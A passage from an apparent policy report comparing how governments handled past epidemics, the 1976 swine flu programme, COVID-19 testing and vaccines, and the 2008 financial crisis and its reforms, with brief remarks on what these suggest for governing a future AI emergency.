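All five places with an earlier outbreak avoided the worst results, which modestly supports the hopeful claim. Canada's excess death rate, for example, was far below those of Britain and the United States. But four countries without an earlier outbreak did about as well, so experience was not necessary. Geography may also explain part of the pattern, because Taiwan and Singapore are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed. The estimates for Taiwan and South Korea are statistically indistinguishable from zero,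 and Hong Kong's excess deaths were probably not due to COVID-19. The dataset has no figures for mainland China.

One direct test found no benefit from experience with earlier epidemics. *Learning from the past* (Weiner, Swiatek and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 902 spine surgeons in 91 countries in the spring of 2020. Those who had worked through an earlier epidemic were about as likely as the others to have access to COVID-19 testing (84.5% against 82.2%) and to have enough protective equipment (51.9% against 48.7%).

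The survey provides little evidence about governments, however. Half of the experienced surgeons had worked through the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was mild in many countries, and only 17 people reported experience of MERS. The researchers adjusted for region, city size and training only where the raw answers already differed somewhat, so the figures for testing and equipment are unadjusted. A surgeon may also have experience of an epidemic in a country that changed no laws in response, and surgeons in South Korea would have benefited from the reforms even if they had never treated a MERS patient.

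### How long the advantage lasted

The death estimates stop just as Taiwan's early success began to fail. Taiwan had recorded about a dozen COVID-19 deaths by mid-May 2021, when an outbreak spread through Taipei, and about 140 by the end of May. Only around 1% of its people had received a vaccine dose. Taiwan had trouble buying vaccines, partly because of its dispute with Beijing, but months without local infections had also given people little reason to get vaccinated quickly.

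South Korea began vaccinating in late February 2021, about 11 weeks after Britain, but it caught up by the end of the year, when more than four-fifths of its people were fully vaccinated. By February 2022 it could run about 850,000 tests a day, but the Omicron variant spread too fast for officials to trace contacts as they had in 2020, and they largely stopped. Most of South Korea's COVID-19 deaths came in 2022. By then vaccines protected most people, so holding the virus back for two years had still saved many lives.

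Hong Kong shows how narrow these lessons could be. It kept infections very low for two years, but many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived in early 2022, and for some weeks its death rate was among the highest in the world. People had learned from SARS to wear masks, close borders and isolate the sick, but that outbreak ended without a vaccine, so it gave them no practice in persuading older people to accept one.

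The table scores the four governments on the five tasks, mainly for the first year.

| Task | South Korea | Taiwan | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Good | Good | Mixed: saw the first reports, then rated the risk as low | Poor |
| Deciding | Good | Good | Poor until mid-March 2020 | Mixed: late, then drastic |
| Delivering | Good on tests, slow on vaccines | Good at the border, slow on vaccines | Mixed: poor stockpile, better buying later | Good once national leaders acted |
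| Coordinating | Good, especially with private laboratories | Good at home | Poor on data | Poor between Wuhan and Beijing |
| Learning from the earlier outbreak | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed: new system, same incentives |

### Why some lessons lasted

Witek and Schwartz draw on a theory that vigilance starts to relax within a year or two of a disaster and is largely gone within ten. South Korea, which had less than five years between its two crises, and Canada, which had 17, both fit the theory. Taiwan does not, because it also had 17 years between crises but stayed vigilant.

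South Korea's advantage seems to have come mainly from giving officials new legal powers. Once the law let them authorise a test kit or request phone records, those powers would remain in force even if people forgot MERS. Canada created an agency, plans and a stockpile, all of which needed money and attention every year. It never finished the review of legal powers over health data that its auditors had requested in 2008.

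An agency also needs some protection from politicians. A later Canadian government changed the chief public health officer's role from running the agency to advising it, and Witek and Schwartz argue that such bodies should answer to parliament so that ministers can't easily weaken them. Practice mattered too. South Korea used its new procedure on Zika before COVID-19, whereas Canada held its large exercise too late and Britain held exercises but did little about the results.

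China had a new system, a national disease agency and recent experience of a very similar virus, but still failed to give early warning. Such reforms also depend on people being able to report bad news without punishment. It is hard to say how much each condition contributed, because South Korea met nearly all of them and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

COVID-19 was also an unusually easy test of learning, because its virus was so similar to earlier ones. South Korea's disease agency had been working on a general coronavirus test since 2017, and Park and colleagues say that a completely new pathogen would take longer to prepare for. South Korea's record therefore shows that a government can learn to handle a second coronavirus much better than the first. It is much weaker evidence about a different kind of emergency, such as one caused by AI, since even during COVID-19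 the lessons of MERS helped far more with testing than with vaccines.

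## Swine flu in 1976, and tests and vaccines in 2020, in the United States

In 2020 the United States did much worse than South Korea at testing and much better at producing vaccines. The federal government left the country almost without tests for weeks, then helped companies produce vaccines faster than anyone had before. In 1976 it had also run an emergency vaccination drive, against a swine flu pandemic that never came. These three episodes help show whether a government is competent in general or only at particular tasks.

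### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976 influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died after going on an overnight hike while ill. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the recruits, including the one who died. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but investigators traced every human case they found outside the base to pigs.

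On 10 March 1976 the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met to discuss swine flu. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned. None argued for a number at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered.

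Within days, the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo calling a pandemic a "strong possibility" and proposing to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Five days earlier, estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2% to 20%.

Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, so they needed a decision within about two weeks. This deadline applied only to making the vaccine, not to giving it, but Sencer combined both in a single decision. He did so because protection takes about two weeks to develop after an injection, and his staff feared that air travellers would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Officials also imagined what people would say if Americans died while the vaccine sat in refrigerators.

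On 24 March 1976, President Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected to a swine flu vaccination programme, and nobody spoke. He announced the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was clearly real.

The programme started late because insurers would not cover the manufacturers, and Congress had to make the government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died after receiving injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The deaths were coincidental, and officials could have warned the public beforehand that some people would die by chance soon after vaccination. Then doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and sometimes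 fatal illness, among vaccinated people.

The government stopped the programme on 16 December. By then it had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Only one new case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs had appeared. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases of the syndrome between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. It estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies nearly 400 extra cases.

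### Whether it was a mistake

Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from vaccine-related Guillain-Barré syndrome at about one in two million, so vaccinating 213 million people would have killed about 100. Suppose, hypothetically, that in a pandemic, vaccinating everyone in advance would save 5,000 more lives than waiting with a full stockpile. Counting only deaths, advance vaccination is worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 2% (100 divided by 5,000).

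In March most of the advisers thought the chance was at least that high. By October, after months without another outbreak, it was probably much lower, but nobody had agreed in advance when to reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have ordered the vaccine at once and begun injections only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the programme they had run. They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that $137 million was little compared with the cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for making the vaccine but a weaker one for injecting it in October. Even they call the decision to begin immunisation "worthy of serious question and debate". However, waiting also carried a risk. Some sceptical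 officials thought they could have vaccinated people within two months of the virus reappearing, but influenza can spread a long way in that time.

The programme hurt the CDC more than it hurt public health. Neustadt and Fineberg saw little sign that it had changed public attitudes, but journalists, politicians and doctors remembered it as a fiasco. The next administration replaced Sencer. The agency had risked its reputation by emphasising the worst case, although nearly all its advisers had told it that the most likely outcome was no pandemic.

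### Weeks without a test

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. The CDC usually develops the first American test for a new disease, and it assigned the COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. These details come from *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General.

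To check the kit, the scientists needed copies of the virus's genetic material. Outside manufacturers could not supply it for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made it while also making the kit's ingredients. That laboratory would normally avoid doing both at once, because a trace of the viral material in the ingredients can make a test positive for everyone. The CDC later concluded that contamination, and possibly a design flaw, had caused false positives. Its staff had been working from about four different versions of the quality-control procedure, and they shipped the kits before they finished checking them.

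A faulty kit would have mattered less if other laboratories had been testing too. Normally, a hospital laboratory could generally develop its own test and use it on patients without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. But on 4 February the health secretary declared that the emergency justified special authorisations for tests, and the FDA expected these laboratories to get one before using their tests. Officials had designed the procedure to speed up new products, but at first it slowed these tests down.

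| Date in 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Confirms first case | Confirms first case |
| 4 February | Authorises the CDC's kit and no other | Authorises its first commercial kit |
| 7 February | Has sent kits to 110 public health laboratories | Has 47 medical institutions ready to run tests |
| 21 February | Has only seven public health laboratories using the kit | Is testing about 9,000 church members in Daegu |
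| 28–29 February | Sends out a working kit and lets other laboratories use their own tests | Continues mass testing |

The FDA dealt with test developers, not the laboratories using the tests, so it didn't know how little testing they were doing. Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies* recounts that the agency learned of the problem from the media and asked the CDC, whose answer on 21 February surprised the FDA. The country lost about three weeks between receiving the first kits and getting one that worked. During that time, officials mostly saved tests for people who had been to China or met a known patient, so they had little chance of finding local spread.

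The FDA had reason to be cautious, as became clear when it loosened its review of tests. It authorised more than 100 by the end of May and let others go on sale with little or no review, and some worked so badly that it had to step in again. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between availability and quality. In February, though, the country had neither, because the only authorised test did not work in most places.

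### How Operation Warp Speed worked

Developing a vaccine normally takes years, partly because companies take one financial risk at a time. They run a small safety trial, study the results, raise money for a larger trial, and build factories only when they expect approval. Operation Warp Speed, which President Trump announced on 15 May 2020, moved most of that risk to the government. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021.

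The government backed six vaccines of three types. Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA, which gives cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry the instructions, while Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GSK made the viral protein directly. If each type had an independent 50% chance of working, backing all three gave an 87.5% chance that at least one would work.

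The federal government also ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. It paid for most of the other companies' trials and manufacturing in advance, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away.

The companies saved time mostly by overlapping steps that they would normally take in sequence, which reduced the waiting between them. Moderna gave its first volunteers the vaccine on 16 March, started a trial with 30,000 people on 27 July, and manufactured doses while that trial ran. The companies still ran large trials, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data on at least half of the participants before it would authorise a vaccine.

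Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, ran the scientific side, and Gustave Perna, an army general, ran manufacturing and supply. They answered directly to the health and defence secretaries, so a company that needed a scarce material or a building permit knew whom to call.

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. It authorised Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The other two vaccines backed by Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, never received American authorisation. The programme's budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion.

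The programme was much less successful at getting people vaccinated. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose. They had planned shipments to the states in detail but left most of the work of giving injections to overstretched local health departments.

Estimates of the lives saved by vaccines vary widely. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, published a model estimating that vaccines prevented 3.2 million American deaths by November 2022. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million worldwide up to 2024. A more cautious study compared states that vaccinated faster with those that vaccinated more slowly, and put the American figure at up to 140,000 by early May 2021. Even at that figure, each death prevented would have cost about $130,000, far less than American agencies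 usually accept for safety rules.

These are estimates of the vaccines' effects, and Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit. Pfizer took no federal money for development and would probably have produced its vaccine anyway. Hanney, Straus and Holmes (2022), in *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, also point to years of earlier mRNA research in the United States and Germany. Warp Speed mainly made large numbers of doses available sooner. More than 3,000 Americans were dying on many days in January 2021, so having those doses a few months earlier mattered a great deal.

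### Why the same government did one well and the other badly

Work on the tests and the vaccines began with the same viral genome, which Chinese scientists published in January 2020. The government spent far more on vaccines, but a few million dollars would have been plenty for a test. More importantly, it relied on a single test and made it hard for others to compete, while it paid several companies to develop competing vaccines. Contamination in one laboratory could therefore stop nearly all testing, whereas delays at AstraZeneca and Sanofi hardly affected the vaccine supply.

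The government also gave vaccines and tests to different kinds of organisation. Warp Speed relied on companies that already knew how to manufacture medicines, while the CDC asked researchers to manufacture tests, and nobody above them supervised the work. The CDC's laboratory task force only passed on progress reports, and senior managers, most of whom were not scientists, trusted the laboratory. Neustadt and Fineberg made a similar judgement about the 1976 programme, that the CDC was excellent at other things but "way over its head" running a national programme. This looks like a lasting weakness of one agency, which is some evidence that competence, or a lack of it, can persist within part of a government.

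Timing mattered at least as much. Tests had to be ready in February, when few Americans had fallen ill and many people thought the danger was exaggerated. Warp Speed started in mid-May, after more than 80,000 Americans had died and it was clear that a vaccine was worth billions of dollars. Warp Speed therefore shows what the government can do once a threat is obvious, but it is little evidence of whether the government can act before then.

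The government had learned something from 1976. A 2005 law already protected vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits, so they did not spend the summer of 2020 arguing about insurance. Warp Speed also separated making a vaccine from using it, which Sencer had not done. The government bought doses early but gave none to the public until the trials had finished.

| Task | Swine flu, 1976 | Tests, early 2020 | Operation Warp Speed |
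|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Good | Poor: the FDA learned of the testing gap from the media | Barely tested, as the threat was obvious |
| Deciding | Poor: no plan for changing course | Poor: relied on one test until 29 February | Good |
| Delivering | Mixed: late start, then record numbers | Poor | Good at making doses, mixed at giving them |
| Coordinating | Mixed: results varied widely between states | Poor between the CDC, the FDA and laboratories | Good with companies, weaker with states |
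| Learning | Mixed: fixed liability, but not the CDC's weakness in running large projects | Mixed: new emergency plans for laboratories, not yet used in a pandemic | Poor: later leaders cut mRNA work |

### Uptake and the retreat from mRNA

By the end of 2021, 63% of Americans were fully vaccinated, the lowest share among the seven countries that Hanney and colleagues compared. The share was 66.9% in Brazil and 77.2% in Canada. The United States had ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, and its low vaccination rate was not due to a shortage of doses.

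Vaccination had become partisan, even though a Republican president had started Warp Speed. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied registered voters in Florida and Ohio and found that, once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. They had no data on which voters had been vaccinated, but the gap was widest in counties with low vaccination rates. In a few months, Warp Speed's money could not build the trust that Bollyky and colleagues linked to higher vaccination rates.

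In Trump's second term, his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, reversed much of the government's support for them. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a contract with Moderna, worth more than $700 million, for a bird flu vaccine. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine committee, which had met about swine flu in March 1976. In August the department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, but agreed to about a week later.

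A government can therefore deliberately give up a skill. South Korea kept its emergency testing powers because they were written into law, but Warp Speed was a temporary programme that depended on contracts, which a later health secretary could cancel. Companies still have the knowledge, but they may hesitate to invest if they doubt that Washington will buy from them.

### Too late or too much

Americans still disagree about what went wrong in 2020. Many public health experts think the government acted too late. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that imposing the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented about half of the deaths reported by 3 May 2020. The estimate assumes that people would have complied just as well when the danger was less visible.

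The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that governments imposed broad closures without good evidence that they would work and without seriously weighing the harms, which fell heavily on children and on people who couldn't work from home. Before 2020, experts had doubted that such measures would achieve much. Macedo and Lee also find that Democratic-led states, which generally kept restrictions for longer, had about the same death rates as Republican-led ones until vaccines arrived.

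They also object to how officials treated dissent. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting vulnerable people and letting others live normally. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), privately called for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three scientists, became director of the NIH in 2025 and defended the mRNA cuts partly on the grounds that the public did not trust the technology.

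The comparison between states is weaker evidence than it looks, because the virus reached crowded north-eastern states first, governors tightened rules in response to deaths, and many people stayed at home without orders. The older plans are also a poor guide, because experts wrote them mainly for influenza, as in Britain. But Macedo and Lee have a stronger case about schools, since many American schools stayed closed long after most European countries had reopened theirs.

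The two sides are partly describing different months. Without enough tests, officials can't tell where a virus is spreading, so they have to choose between doing little and restricting everyone. South Korea, which could track the spread, avoided a national lockdown in 2020. Some of the overreaction in the spring therefore resulted from the underreaction in February, although that can't explain closures that lasted into 2021.

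The two diagnoses lead to different forecasts and preparations for AI. If the main failure was acting too late, governments will probably do little about a dangerous AI system until it has caused visible harm, and officials need powers to inspect or stop one on incomplete evidence. If the main failure was acting too broadly and closing off debate, the greater danger comes after a first serious accident, when a frightened government might impose sweeping rules on the advice of a small group and be slow to revise them. In that case, emergency AI rules would need expiry dates, a public estimate of their costs, and protection for experts who disagree.

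Anyone who prefers early action also has to accept more cases like 1976. A government that acts whenever it sees a 10% chance of disaster will raise a false alarm nine times out of ten, even if its estimates are perfect, and each one may make the next warning harder to believe. Asking Alexander's question would help, because an agency that states the odds openly and says beforehand what evidence would make it stop is more likely to keep its credibility when the disaster doesn't happen.

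## The financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the later tests of its reforms

The rescue of the banks in 2008 is probably the best modern example of governments acting together very quickly. American lenders had for years made mortgages to people who could not afford them, and banks had bundled the loans into bonds and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms held the losses, so banks and investors stopped lending to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Within a month the United States, Britain and the euro area had promised to put public money into their banks and guarantee their borrowing. But officials had done little about the danger during the years it was growing.

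### Missed warnings

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a conference of central bankers that new financial products and the way bankers were paid encouraged hidden risks. He thought banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the argument largely misguided. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, said he did not expect trouble with risky mortgages to spread significantly to the wider economy.

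Warnings of a crash are easy to find afterwards, because some economist is nearly always predicting one. The Fed's inaction on mortgages is harder to excuse. A 1994 law had given it the power to restrict abusive home loans by any lender, but it didn't issue broad rules until July 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, though its four Republican appointees dissented.

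### Predicting which countries would suffer

After the crisis, the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF to help give early warning of the next one. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) tests whether anyone could have predicted how badly each country would suffer in 2008. It covers 107 countries, including all those with an income per person of at least $10,000 in 2003, and those with at least $4,000 and a population of at least a million.

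No single number measures the severity of a financial crisis, so the model treats severity, *s*, as a hidden variable that affects four observable ones: economic growth, the stock market, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. For each of these, *y* = *βs* + error. Severity in turn depends on conditions before the crisis, *x*, so *s* = *γx* + error. The model estimates both equations together. If *γ* for house prices, for example, is clearly different from zero, earlier house prices help predict how badly a country suffered.

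They tested more than sixty conditions from 2006 or earlier as predictors of severity, one at a time, controlling for population and income. The only robust predictor was how much the stock market had grown relative to the economy between 2003 and 2006. The rise in house prices did not predict severity, and neither did the quality of regulation, the strictness of bank capital rules or the powers of bank supervisors. Ratings of financial regulation therefore predicted outcomes no better than the health scores did for COVID-19. Several other conditions were statistically significant in one version of the model but not in another, which is unsurprising because about three of sixty useless indicators would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

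Their measure of severity ranks the United States, where the crisis began, only 27th, and Japan lower still, because the yen rose while Japan's economy shrank. South Korea and New Zealand, which later did well against COVID-19, come seventh and eighth, partly because their currencies fell sharply. The ranking does not measure government competence, because a country can suffer badly from a shock that its government handles well.

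Rose and Spiegel (2011), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, repeated the search with data for 2009 and again found few reliable indicators. In a companion to the first study, they found that countries with heavy investments in the United States, or heavy trade with it, fared no worse than others.

Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, were more successful. To avoid choosing indicators with hindsight, they reviewed 83 earlier studies to find the indicators that had most often predicted past crises. The top indicator was a country's foreign currency reserves, and reserves in 2007 consistently predicted which countries the crisis hit. Frankel and Saravelos think their results are clearer mainly because they dated the crisis from September 2008 to March 2009, whereas Rose and Spiegel used calendar-year figures, which mix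 the crisis with the months before it.

Reserves are money that a government can spend at once, so their success as an indicator suggests that readily available resources are a better guide than ratings of institutions. However, Frankel and Saravelos studied countries to which the crisis had spread from elsewhere, and their indicator would not have identified the United States as the place where it would start.

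### How governments stopped the panic

A bank lends out most of the money its depositors could demand back, so even a healthy bank can fail if they all want it at once, and fear of that failure leads more of them to withdraw. A central bank can stop the run by lending the bank cash against its loans and bonds. In 2008 the run was mostly on firms that took no ordinary deposits and had no regular access to such loans, so officials had to stretch old powers or ask for new ones.

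| Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Fed loans for the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG | Existing: a 1932 law on lending in emergencies |
| US guarantee for money-market funds, which savers use like bank accounts | Existing: a Treasury fund from 1934, meant to stabilise the dollar |
| US guarantee of new bank debt | Existing: an exception in a 1991 law on failing banks |
| Dollars for foreign central banks | Existing |
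| Britain's nationalisation of the bank Northern Rock | New law, February 2008 |
| US takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | New law, July 2008 |
| US capital for banks | New law, October 2008 |

Officials could act much faster with powers they already had. The Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman failed. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected the bill nine days later, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage bonds, but the law was broad enough for it to buy shares in banks instead. Britain announced a similar plan on 8 October, and on 14 October the US Treasury said it would put $125 billion into nine large banks.

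Officials also made mistakes. The Fed said it had no legal power to save Lehman because the firm lacked adequate collateral, but the economist Laurence Ball has since argued that Lehman had enough. On 30 September, Ireland took only hours to guarantee the debts of its main banks, worth more than twice the country's annual output. Acting that fast was dangerous because the government didn't know how much it might have to pay. The banks' losses were much larger than ministers had believed, and two years later Ireland needed a rescue itself.

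European banks had also borrowed heavily in dollars, which their own central banks couldn't create. In a currency swap, the Fed gave the European Central Bank dollars in exchange for euros, and the two agreed to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The European Central Bank then lent the dollars to its banks and bore the loss if one of them failed. In October 2008 the G7 countries and Switzerland agreed to unlimited swaps, according to *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner, 2012), and the Fed then extended its swaps to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Without such swaps, banks could collapse, as Iceland's three big banks all did within days. Their debts were far larger than the country's economy and mostly in foreign currencies.

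The G20 became the main forum for the response. Its leaders met for the first time in November 2008, and in April 2009 they agreed to triple the IMF's reserves to $750 billion. They also turned a small group of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules, and admitted the G20's developing countries to it. The board can't force governments to act, but its members promise to adopt common standards and review one another's progress. Since 2011 it has also published a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and these banks must hold extra capital.

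### Whether the system worked

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in 2012 that "the system worked". World industrial output fell faster in the first nine months of the crisis than it had after the 1929 crash, but after four years it was 10% above its starting point, whereas four years into the Great Depression it was a third below. Of the G20 governments, 17 broke a promise not to restrict trade within six months of making it, but the restrictions in the first year affected less than 0.8% of world trade.

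He doesn't think a shared sense of crisis explains this, because the Depression was also a shared crisis and governments failed to cooperate then. He gives more weight to the financial power of the United States, to international institutions that already existed, and to economists' broad agreement on what to do. Trade supports his view, since both American leadership and the international response were weaker there than in finance.

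Even a critical reviewer of Drezner's later book, writing in Boston Review, grants that the world avoided another Great Depression, but that is a low standard. Drezner accepts that rich countries recovered weakly, and he was writing before the euro crisis had ended.

Critics think governments saved the banks but left the causes of the crisis in place. The American government paid AIG's trading partners, many of them large banks, in full. Its main programme for struggling homeowners aimed to help three to four million families, but had permanently reduced the payments of only about half a million by the end of 2010. Some big banks grew by taking over failing rivals, and investors now had good reason to expect another rescue. The London think tank Chatham House says poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

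Defenders of the rescue point out that the Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion. But no private investor would have offered such terms in October 2008, so the banks still received a large subsidy. Both sides can be right, since Drezner is judging whether governments prevented a collapse, while his critics are mostly asking who paid for the rescue and whether it made another crisis more likely.

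### What the reforms changed

Basel III is an international agreement on how much capital and cash banks should hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and doesn't have to be repaid. A bank with $100 of loans and $3 of capital is bankrupt if it loses 4% of the loans, but with $10 of capital it survives. The agreement raised the basic minimum for capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, counting safe assets for less, and added a buffer of 2.5%. It also requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold bonds to last through 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Governments agreed to this in two years despite fierce opposition from the banks, while the previous version took more than six.

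Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The act strengthened the Fed's yearly stress tests, in which the Fed estimates whether each large bank would survive a hypothetical severe recession. It also made large firms plan for their own failure, gave the government a way to wind them up, and created an agency to protect borrowers.

Congress also removed some of the powers that officials had used in 2008. The Fed can no longer rescue a single failing firm and needs the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending. The agency that insures deposits needs Congress's consent before it guarantees bank debt as widely as it did in 2008, and the Treasury may not use its Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money-market funds. These limits responded to criticism of the bailouts, but they made the next emergency response depend more on politicians.

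### The market turmoil of March 2020

When COVID-19 spread in March 2020, investors rushed to sell assets for cash. They even sold US government bonds, normally the safest asset, faster than dealers could buy them. The Fed cut interest rates almost to zero, bought about $1 trillion of the bonds in roughly a month, reopened the swaps and revived several of its lending programmes from 2008. It also promised to buy company bonds. That announcement restarted lending to companies, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion of company bonds. Congress temporarily lifted some of its own restrictions on guarantees.

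All this happened while the United States was still short of COVID-19 tests, which is more evidence that competence varies between agencies of the same government. The Fed had staff who had run the 2008 programmes, documents they could reuse and a problem they recognised. South Korea's disease agency had similar advantages when it reused its procedure for approving tests.

Banks came through March 2020 well, partly because they held much more capital than before the 2007–2009 crisis. Problems arose in areas the reforms had reached less, such as hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to trade government bonds. Money-market funds needed a rescue for the second time in 12 years. A 2014 rule had let them block withdrawals when they ran short of cash, which gave investors a reason to get out early. Regulators dropped the rule in 2023.

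### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual had lost $19 billion over 16 days, so the run on Silicon Valley Bank was more than 30 times as fast in dollars per day.

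In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that its own supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors nonetheless rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021. In 2022 they spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements, but the bank failed before they delivered it. In mid-February 2023, Federal Reserve staff described the bank as a significant risk in a briefing to the Fed's board. So the Fed had noticed many of the problems, and its main failures were in judging their importance and acting on them.

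The reviewers also blamed the loosening of the rules. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Fed decide whether to apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed also relaxed its own standards, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The bank would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them.

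Under the old rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and would have had to respond. That might not have saved it, because the 30-day rule generally assumes that a bank could lose 40% of its uninsured business deposits in a month, and this bank was losing most of its deposits in two days. ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) notes that the Federal Reserve's review itself conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

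In testimony that the House Oversight Committee (2023) published, a witness argued instead that supervisors had been assertive enough but had focused on compliance processes and neglected the risks that destroyed the bank. The Fed's record partly supports him, since supervisors did not treat interest rates as a serious risk for the bank until late 2022. But many of their criticisms concerned the bank's risk management, which was its central weakness.

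On 12 March the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones, and the Fed offered other banks loans against the face value of their bonds. A week later Switzerland faced the collapse of Credit Suisse, which was on the Financial Stability Board's list and had a plan for being wound up. The Swiss government set the plan aside and used emergency law to arrange a takeover by its rival UBS. In both countries officials again preferred a quick rescue to the procedures they had designed after 2008.

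### Bank rules in 2026

Michael Barr, who oversaw the Fed's 2023 review, proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, and banks lobbied hard against the plan. In March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies replaced it with three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the new proposals would cut the requirements by about 4.8%. A bank that now has to hold $100 billion in capital would need about $95 billion, compared with $120 billion under Barr's plan.

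EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Fed was preparing to finalise its version of Basel III. That is 16 years after the G20 approved the agreement and nine after regulators settled its last details. The pressure group Better Markets has sued, accusing Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as head of supervision, of secretly meeting bank chiefs about the rules. The Fed calls the suit premature (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

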